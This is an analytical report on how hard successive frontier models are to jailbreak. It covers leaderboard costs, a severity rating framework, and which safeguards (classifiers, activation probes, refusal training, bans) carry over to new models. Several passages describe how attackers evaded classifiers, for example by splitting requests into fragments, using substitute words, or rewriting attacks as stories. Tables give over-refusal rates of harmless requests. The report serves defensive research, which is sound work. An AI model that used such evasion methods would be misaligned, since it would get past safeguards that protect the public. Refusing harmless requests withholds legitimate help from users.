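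Better evidence came from Timm and colleagues' tests at the end of July. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the researchers had spent more than $14,200 on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding any. They used publicly known techniques and describe the test as a minimum standard, so passing it doesn't make a model secure. Someone has since found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, as AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* notes, and someone could find one for Fable 5 too.

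The test also looked for universal jailbreaks, while Amazon reported a narrow one. A model can resist every universal jailbreak in a search and still have narrow gaps like the one that led to Fable 5 being taken offline. The AI Frontiers article, co-written by someone who has researched universal jailbreaks, calls the Amazon finding an "alleged" narrow jailbreak but considers narrow ones dangerous in high-risk fields. It adds that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and argues that the stakes of misuse rise with every release.

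According to Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, and nobody had taken Haiku 4.5 off the market for it. Officials reacted to what Fable 5 might do if someone found a better jailbreak. That is understandable, since a small weakness in the safeguards of a very capable model may be a sign of larger ones. But a company can then have less room for error with a new model, even if its safeguards are the strongest the company has ever built.

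### Rating a jailbreak by what it adds

Part of the trouble in June was that there was no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Software security has had one for years, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws so that companies know what to fix first. Anthropic proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back, and was drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this as AI companies reaching a conclusion that people who manage software flaws had reached long before.

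In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | What a 0 means | What a 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools and models | About as capable in attacks as a model with no safeguards |
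| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it throughout | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two likelihood, and together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and limits how far the other scores can move the result. If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing he couldn't get elsewhere, its ease of use hardly matters. A zero means that a company's ordinary procedures are enough to handle the jailbreak, not that the company should ignore it. The forum advises against relying on the system yet, and Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum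 is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to the draft that Anthropic published in July, though it couldn't confirm whether Anthropic had helped to write it. Both compare a jailbreak with whatever else is available at the time:

capability gain = what the jailbroken model lets an attacker do − what he could already do without it

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a very widely used piece of software. Someone who used a jailbroken model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have gained an enormous advantage. Someone who gets a jailbroken model to do the same thing today gains nothing, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

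Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with no capability gain gets the lowest rating, "informational," whatever its other scores. If the company's tests on weaker models were right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have received that rating at first. The draft lets people raise a rating if, for instance, they think the scoring underestimates the danger, so officials could still have argued for a higher one. Speed would also have been a problem, because someone has to run the other models before scoring the gain, and the government acted three days after the release.

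The first term in the formula changes when the developer releases a new model, and the baseline changes when other companies do. Suppose a persuasion technique works equally well on an old model and its successor. It may score 0 for capability gain on the old model, because free tools can do as much, and 3 on the new one. A company that keeps a file of rated jailbreaks therefore has to rate them again for each new model, even if it has confirmed that none of them works better than before. A year later, some of the high scores may have dropped because other companies' models have caught up. Records of ordinary software flaws are easier to maintain, since a CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, regardless of what other attack tools exist.

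A moving baseline makes sense for deciding what to patch first, because an engineer with two jailbreaks to fix should start with the one that gives attackers something they don't already have. It works less well as a measure of how much danger the public is in. If attackers can jailbreak equally capable models from several companies, each jailbreak could score low because it adds little to the others, even though together they have made serious attacks much easier. The example in Tom's Hardware counts other language models with weaker safeguards among the alternatives, so one company's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak for another company's model. A universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 to find, so this could happen whenever a poorly protected model catches up with the best ones.

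## Which defenses carry over to the next model, and which must be rebuilt?

Bans, identity checks and records of past attacks carry over almost completely, because they don't depend on the model. A safeguard classifier can usually move to the next model too, but it needs updating. Developers have to redo activation probes, and usually refusal training, for each new model, though they can reuse the training examples.

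| Layer | What carries over | What is lost | Cost of restoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Training examples, knowledge of past weak spots | The trained behavior, unless the new model builds on the old one's weights | Another round of safety training, with uncertain results |
| Safeguard classifiers | The written policy, the training data and usually the classifier itself | Coverage of new subjects, new kinds of input and new attacks | New examples and retraining, without touching the main model |
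| Activation probes | Labeled examples and the probe's design | The probe itself | Little computing, unless inputs have become much longer |
| Bans and identity checks | Nearly everything | Access rules set for a less dangerous model | A review of who may use what |
| Jailbreak reports and bounties | The reports, as training examples and tests | Severity ratings, and knowledge of which attacks still work | Retesting the reports |
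| Automated red-teaming | The attack programs | Most of the prompts they found | A new search, which can take a lot of computing |
| Staff expertise | Knowledge of policies, tools and types of attack | Familiarity with the old model's quirks | Time with the new model before release |

### Refusal training

A model trained from scratch must go through refusal training again, while a point release built on the same weights may keep most of what the earlier model learned. Developers can reuse the old training examples and add new ones each time. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added biology examples in areas where earlier models had refused too little or too much.

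OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for four successive models on biology requests, with the safeguards around the model switched off:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to the most severe requests | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe answers to dual-use requests | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

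OpenAI balanced safety and helpfulness differently in each model. GPT-5.4 gave the safest answers but refused about 30% of harmless requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, refused about 1% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe ones, up from 4.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight safety regression. The test includes red-teaming prompts, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use.

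### Classifiers trained from a written policy

A safeguard classifier reads text, so a developer can put an existing one in front of a new model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are also easy to retrain, because the training starts from a document. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution," a list of rules in plain language about what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals, for example, and allows explanations of high-school chemistry.
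2. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, and answers to them.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results, together with a pool of harmless text. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and can stop it partway through.

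To cover a new danger, Anthropic can add categories to the constitution and run the process again. Developers can use the resulting examples with different models and to train different types of safeguard, including activation probes.

Anthropic tested a prototype defense by inviting 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with bounties of up to $15,000. About 183 of them took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No single jailbreak got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model gave. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. An improved version, trained on a constitution about chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused only an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added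 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers on a sample of prompts from the bounty program. With no safeguards, 16% of the prompts got harmful answers. Refusal training lowered this only to 14%, while adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2% and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the reduction against these attacks therefore came from the classifiers, which can carry over to a new model, rather than from refusal training, which would be lost. The protected model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and refusal training may be more effective in current models.

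Attackers later found two weaknesses in this design, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to fix in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking fragments and had the model put them together. Others got the model to answer in substitute words that made sense only alongside the question, which the second classifier didn't receive.

Anthropic replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation before it. An ordinary prompt classifier could do this job without special training. To reduce compute, Anthropic then added a lighter classifier that screens every conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final version, an activation probe does this first screening.

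| System | Model protected | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

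A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight. But experts working outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

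The final system uses far less compute than the others, but it's hard to tell whether it is also more secure than the two before it. Testers found one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with about 1.7 expected at the previous system's rate.

The table also doesn't show how effective an unchanged classifier would remain on a new model, because the classifier and the model changed together. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it matters little which model is protected, since the classifier provides most of the system's robustness. The earlier comparison of layers supports this, though it covers only one model.

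### Why an activation probe works on only one model

A simple probe multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the model's internal state at one point in the text, w is the list of weights the probe learned, and b is a constant. Each weight applies to one position in h. In a new model, h may have a different length, and even if the length is the same, a given position will probably represent something else.

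OpenAI therefore trains its probes, which it calls activation classifiers, separately for each model. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra each have their own set. If a probe detects a suspicious pattern while the model is answering, the system pauses the answer until a separate check determines whether it is harmful. OpenAI also reused the text classifiers that flagged biology and cybersecurity conversations on GPT-5.5 and earlier models. After updating them, it put them on all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the smallest, which has no probes.

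Probes are easy to rebuild if the developer still has labeled conversations. The developer runs the conversations through the new model, records the model's internal states, and fits new probe weights. Cunningham's team trained a probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on about a quarter of the data they already had for their classifiers, and more data didn't improve it. Running a probe adds almost no computation, since the model has to compute its internal states anyway.

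Probes and text classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together. The final Anthropic system combines their scores for suspicious conversations:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

With a new model, Anthropic has to refit the probe, which has slightly more than half the weight, but it can keep the classifier.

A probe can fail even on the model it was made for, if the inputs change. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the probes saw only short prompts in training. The researchers then tested them on very long prompts, up to about a million tokens, in which computer code surrounded the request:

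| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average ("attention" probe) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over a short window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging scores over a long prompt fails because the harmless tokens dilute the scores of the harmful ones, the same problem that weakened safeguard classifiers on long texts. Suppose 100 harmful tokens each score +4, and 900,000 harmless ones each score −1. The average is about −0.999, nearly the same as for a prompt with no harmful tokens. A probe that keeps only the highest score returns +4, but any of the 900,000 harmless tokens could cause a false alarm. One such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging over ten tokens at a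 time and keeping the highest result mostly avoids both problems.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A developer whose new model accepts much longer inputs may therefore need a new probe design or a much larger training budget.

None of the designs reliably caught deliberately disguised attacks. When another model rewrote each attack as a story, the probe with the short window missed 42% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. Google still uses probes in Gemini. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every prompt, and they can pass doubtful cases to such a model.

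### Learning from each new attack

Developers can improve a classifier without waiting for a new model. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defender could learn from a single successful jailbreak. They used six types of attack, including ciphers and long conversations that gradually approach a forbidden topic. For each type, the defender saw one example, and a language model wrote 1,000 imitations of it aimed at various harmful requests. The researchers then trained a small classifier to recognize the imitations.

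The attack success rate, as judged by another language model, fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same types and by a factor of more than 15 on variants the defender hadn't seen, such as a different cipher. These are averages over three protected models: GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Mistral. The defense started from the same classifier for all three, and refusals of harmless requests barely increased.

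Peng's team also tried blocking attacks with a list of text patterns, much like antivirus signatures. The list worked well on the original types of attack but much less well on the variants. Both methods depend on somebody noticing the first successful attack, which Peng's team assumed would happen.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, followed a detector over a longer period, using 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. OpenAI was also releasing new versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 during those months. A detector trained on the first month and never retrained missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Spam filters are affected by the same kind of drift, although the loss here was far smaller than for the Android malware detectors.

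They then retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions on that week's prompts as the labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, this cut the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Weekly labels from people gave the same result, so human labeling after the first month added nothing measurable. When they started with only a week of human labels, they couldn't get the false alarm rate down to 0.1%, and at 0.3% the detector still missed 2.7% of jailbreaks.

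The task was easier than defending a live system. About three quarters of the jailbreaks came from a pool of 76 texts from one website, so the detector often saw the same text again with a different harmful request attached. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it. The detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two kinds of computer-optimized attack that weren't in the data.

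A second system, built for such cases, removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and checks how many types of harmful answer a test model gives. If there are at least five, the system treats the prompt as a universal jailbreak. It caught 51% and 79% of the successful optimized attacks, because it tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. It needs no training, so a company could use it to find new kinds of attack and add them to the main detector's training data.

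### Does a portable classifier give attackers a fixed target?

If a company uses the same classifier on successive models, an attacker who finds a way past it can keep using that method. A complete reset would at least have stopped the method from working. This has already happened to some extent. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, for example, Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past Anthropic's biology classifier on all three of the tested Claude models that had one.

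A classifier is easier to change than the model it protects. Piet and colleagues retrained theirs weekly, and Anthropic trained a new one during the Fable 5 suspension. A company can also keep the constitution and the examples and use them to train a new classifier from a newer base model, as Anthropic did when it moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5. If the company adds a probe, that part of the defense changes with every model.

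These answers only partly solve the problem. Two classifiers trained on the same examples probably miss some of the same attacks, just as similar language models are vulnerable to some of the same jailbreaks. The attacks that used fragments and substitute words exploited a design in which one classifier read only the question and the other only the answer, so retraining on the old examples wouldn't have fixed the weakness. Still, a company that knows about a weakness can fix it for all its models at once, so using one classifier across models is a disadvantage mainly when attackers know of a weakness and the company doesn't.

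### Bans and identity checks

OpenAI reviews accounts that reach set levels of suspicious activity in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and can restrict, suspend or ban them. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the whole business.

A banned user may be able to open another account, so a ban's effectiveness depends on how well the company checks new customers. OpenAI reserves the most sensitive biology and cybersecurity uses for people and organizations it has vetted. A company can keep its vetting records when it changes models, but a more dangerous model may need stricter conditions for access. For instance, individual members of OpenAI's cybersecurity program must turn on extra account security to keep access to the company's most capable models.

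These checks can also make up for weaknesses in a new model's own refusals, since a company can limit risky abilities to known customers until it finishes testing. They don't stop an attacker who passes them or steals a customer's account.

### Jailbreak reports, automated search and experience

When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards to stop it, and tests it again. Before releasing GPT-5.6, the company also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 29 days on a thousand of them.

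OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With no blocking, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak hardly affected its ability. With the safeguards on, the model initially completed 10.0% of the tasks using the jailbreak. After OpenAI improved the safeguards, that fell to 0%.

That zero applies to only one known attack. In every round of testing that OpenAI describes, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, which would help them work much faster than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

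Four private red-teaming organizations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month. OpenAI used their findings to improve its policies and the safeguards around the model, which are the parts it can most easily reuse on the next model. OpenAI has worked with its outside testers over many launches and says they learn its rules and safeguards over time, so they don't start from scratch with each model. It gives no figures for how much faster this makes them.

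Attack tools can also carry over. In August 2026, OpenAI added results from GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models and improve with practice. GPT-Red is currently best at prompt injection. A tool like this can start attacking a new model as soon as the model runs, though it may need more training to find weaknesses that earlier models didn't have.

Records of old red-teaming attempts are useful for testing defenses that didn't exist at the time. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They used only exchanges from people whose attempts weren't in the training data, so the probes couldn't do well just by recognizing familiar examples.

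### Old attacks as regression tests

Software developers rerun old tests after each update to check that nothing has broken. For jailbreaks, the Gemma experiments showed that rerunning the program that generated the prompts on the new model is more informative than replaying the saved prompts. Rerunning published attacks has been difficult because their code, test requests and criteria for success differ.

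*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) describes a system that converts research papers into attack programs with a common format. An automated planner turns each paper into a specification, a coder writes the program, and an auditor checks it. This takes about 28 minutes per attack.

The team reproduced 30 attacks this way. On average, the success rates were within 0.3 percentage points of the published ones, but individual attacks may differ by more because overshoots and undershoots cancel out in the average. The team then ran all 30 attacks against ten models using the same harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged every answer.

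GPT-5.1's results ranged from 0% for several attacks to 94% for one, with an average of 29.5%. One of the attacks that failed completely was TAP, the tree search that had worked at least a fifth of the time on every GPT version in Liu and colleagues' study. The most effective kind of attack also changed between OpenAI's models:

| Type of attack | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts its prompts to the model's replies | 71.5% | 26.8% |
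| Tries many independent variants | 45.0% | 50.9% |

If a company had kept only the attacks that worked best on GPT-4, it would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was much safer and missed that the other type of attack worked slightly better than before. Old attacks that now fail are also worth keeping, because a later update may make them work again. Rerunning the whole collection mainly takes computing time, but it covers only known, text-based attacks.

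A test set also becomes less informative as models learn to pass it. OpenAI found that its older tests for forbidden content had become too easy, and built harder ones from conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

OpenAI also reuses ordinary conversations as a test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a sample of ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final reply to each. The new model broke the content rules about as often as the old one overall, but the rate for forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. Such tests can catch small changes that deliberate attacks would miss. But the conversations contain only what people asked the old model, so they poorly predict how people will misuse abilities it didn't have.

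## Have models become harder to jailbreak from release to release?

Some models have become harder to jailbreak, especially in the few subjects their developers defend most heavily, such as biological weapons. Progress has been slower in other subjects and at some other companies. A few new releases, probably including Claude Fable 5.1, are easier to jailbreak than the models they replaced. Most of the evidence comes from short comparisons by different testers under different conditions, so it doesn't establish a single trend.

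### Ten minutes and seven hours

The best-known comparison uses expert time to jailbreak, the time skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute tested two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked on the earlier system. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The two attacks were about equally effective at getting the systems to comply.

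AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second one. But the comparison covers only two systems and one of the most heavily defended subjects. It also measures only whether the system complied, not whether the answers were accurate or a novice could have used them. The later system still failed, like every other system AISI has tested.

The two times also measure different things. The ten-minute attack reused somebody else's discovery, while the seven hours went into developing a new one. If someone published the second attack, the next person could probably use it within minutes too, until the developer blocked it. Part of the 40-fold gap therefore reflects a developer's failure to block a known attack. Blocking known attacks is worthwhile but much easier than making new ones hard to find.

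Luck matters as well, because AISI gives only one time for each system. Suppose that two models are equally hard to jailbreak and that testers have the same chance of success in every hour they search. The chance that the second model takes at least r times as long as the first is then

P = 1 ÷ (1 + r)

For seven hours against ten minutes, r is 42 and the chance is about 2%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For seven hours against six, the chance is 46%, so that difference is almost no evidence of which model is more robust.

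Attack times probably understate how much some safeguards have improved, because attackers have improved too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Xander Davies (2025) calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is looking for better ones. Each time defenders made progress over the team's two years of testing, attackers developed more sophisticated methods. A model that takes seven hours to jailbreak today might have taken the same people much longer two years ago.

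### Investment more than intelligence

AISI attributes the improvement to companies' work on additional training, separate monitoring models, and finding and fixing jailbreaks. Davies says that when he started working on jailbreaks, some people expected smarter models to recognize them and refuse, but AISI hasn't found that to be the main source of improvement.

Part of its evidence comes from a public competition with Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked AI agents. AISI compared each model's resistance to these attacks with its score on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and got an R² of 0.097. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another can account for. Its square root is the size of the correlation:

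√0.097 ≈ 0.31

More capable models tended to be a little harder to attack, but capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness.

This result is stronger evidence that intelligence isn't the main cause than that investment is. AISI doesn't publish what each company spent on safeguards, so nobody can run the same calculation for spending. The competition also covered agents and many kinds of request, whereas the 40-fold comparison covered only biological misuse. Davies himself calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability.

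A comparison within a single model is more convincing. Davies reports that his team took around five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and around 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, so intelligence can't explain the 30-fold difference. The most likely explanation is the extra protection its developer had added for biology. AISI points out that subjects with few harmless uses may also be easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without hindering honest users.

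Companies differ almost as much, with some of the latest models at the time of the talk taking about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. AISI attributes such gaps mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defenses, and partly to which systems it gives the most advanced defenses. A new model can therefore be less robust than an older one from the same company simply because the company left out a layer of defense. Davies's team found that models anyone can download were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

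### The tests of 2026

More recently, AISI researchers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version was effective.

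According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every pre-launch round of testing GPT-5.6. The jailbreaks also worked for long agent tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking benchmarks.

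| System | Subject | Time to a universal jailbreak | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier unnamed system | Biology | 10 minutes | A public attack still worked |
| Later unnamed system | Biology | Over 7 hours | Testers had to develop a new attack |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | The attack also worked on multi-step agent tasks |
| GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Hours, in some rounds | Testers could see the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy |

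The tests in the table are not directly comparable, so the big improvement and later stall it seems to show may not reflect how safeguards changed. Halfway down, the subject changes from biology to cyber, where safeguards are newer and harder to design. A jailbreak that has to keep working through a long agent task is also harder to build than one that gets answers to questions. On GPT-5.6, the testers' inside information would have shortened their search. Six hours on GPT-5.5 could therefore represent stronger or weaker safeguards than seven hours on the unnamed system.

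OpenAI's own comparisons don't establish whether its newer models are harder to jailbreak. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. That figure includes some harmless work and doesn't measure what still gets past the safeguards. In a separate test, OpenAI switched off the outer safeguards and attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapt and escalate over a conversation. Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI is still changing this test and calls the results "directional rather than definitive", but they suggest that any gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 came mostly from the outer safeguards.

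### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues tested several companies' models in the same way, so their leaderboard compares companies more fairly than AISI's times do. The July 2026 edition uses 360 harmful requests, split evenly between chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half are technical requests that outside experts reviewed, and the rest are more openly malicious. An answer counts as a success only if automated judges rate it helpful and relevant and it contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist.

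To keep costs down, the researchers first tried each combination of jailbreak techniques on a few requests, then ran only the most successful combinations on the full set. Out of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. From these counts, the researchers estimated that an attacker using their toolkit would pay $58 to find one universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for cyberattacks alone on Grok 4.5 at $24.

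Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every combination. The figure of more than $14,000 for these two models is an estimate of the minimum an attacker would probably have to spend if a universal jailbreak exists. It isn't a market price or the amount FAR.AI spent.

Finding none in 1,000 tries still leaves room for a great many. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none about 5% of the time:

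(1 − 0.003)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The full set has more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% of it would be over 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer chose also failed on both models, which makes a number that high less likely.

The judges may have missed some universal jailbreaks too. On 600 answers that people also labeled, they overlooked 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures. If they made errors at the same rates everywhere, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to pass the 75% threshold:

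0.98 × 0.764 + 0.02 × 0.023 ≈ 0.75

The judges' errors weren't spread evenly. In biology, the judges missed 33% of real successes. If those misses had been evenly spread, even a perfect jailbreak would have stayed below the threshold, but ten combinations passed it for biology on an earlier Grok model. The test still probably undercounts universal jailbreaks on all the models.

The researchers also found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are more robust than their predecessors. The results for Grok were mixed. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, they included at least about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall on Grok 4.5. The biology result fits AISI's view that robustness improves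 where a company works on it.

Later Grok models may have improved much more. F5 Labs (2026), part of the security company F5, rates models on common jailbreaks and prompt injections, giving safer models higher scores. In July, Grok 4.3 scored 16.25, the lowest of the latest flagship models. In August, F5 Labs reported that Grok 4.5 had entered the ranking at the bottom. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7, at its high setting, third, with a score of 93.31.

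Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 93.08 to 98.00 between July and that later edition, so either the test or Anthropic's service had changed, and small differences mean little. A rise from 16 to 93 is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it shows better resistance to common attacks, not necessarily to new ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in FAR.AI's test, but AISI jailbroke GPT-5.6 in every round of its own. The results are compatible because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, while AISI's experts could keep adjusting theirs. Together, the results mean that someone using well-known tricks would probably fail, but a skilled and persistent team with inside information would probably succeed.

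### Old attacks make new models look good

Automated tests can cover many more models than human experts can, and they often show steady improvement. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful questions. It counted an attack as successful only if the model understood the malicious request and answered it completely. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within the same family.

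Their criterion is strict, so the decline isn't just due to models giving fewer vague answers. But attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models couldn't follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. Some attacks also did much worse than their inventors had reported. These attacks rewrote the harmful question so heavily that the model answered a different one, which a looser judge would have counted as a success.

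All 11 methods were already public, which favors newer models because their developers have had more time to train against published attacks or block them. Timm and colleagues adapted the prompts they found online because they expected companies to have patched their models against the exact wording of the popular ones.

The choice of attacks can also bias the comparison. Researchers tend to publish attacks because they work on current models, so a collection of old attacks mostly reflects old models' weaknesses and could make newer models look safer. A collection chosen to work on the newest models could have the opposite effect. Something like this happened with Gemma, where attacks developed on later generations rarely worked on the first.

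The scores in *aiXamine* (2026), a broad set of safety tests, show how much the choice of attack matters. They run up to 100, and a higher score means more resistance. PAIR rewrites its prompt after each refusal, while the other two kinds of attack don't adapt:

| Model | Direct jailbreaks | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 64.9 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 3 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 0 |
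| Grok 4 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 99.1 | 71.6 | 41 |
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

Grok 4.1 looks nearly as robust as Claude 4.5 in the first two columns, but PAIR is far more effective against Grok. Scores on direct jailbreaks also show little of the progress from Claude 3.5 to Claude 4.5, because the older model already scored 99.1. Each company with more than one model in the table improved against PAIR, so the gains go beyond resistance to fixed prompts. But PAIR dates from 2023, so developers have had time to prepare for it too. Other published attacks can still succeed, as Fang and colleagues found with GPT-5.1.

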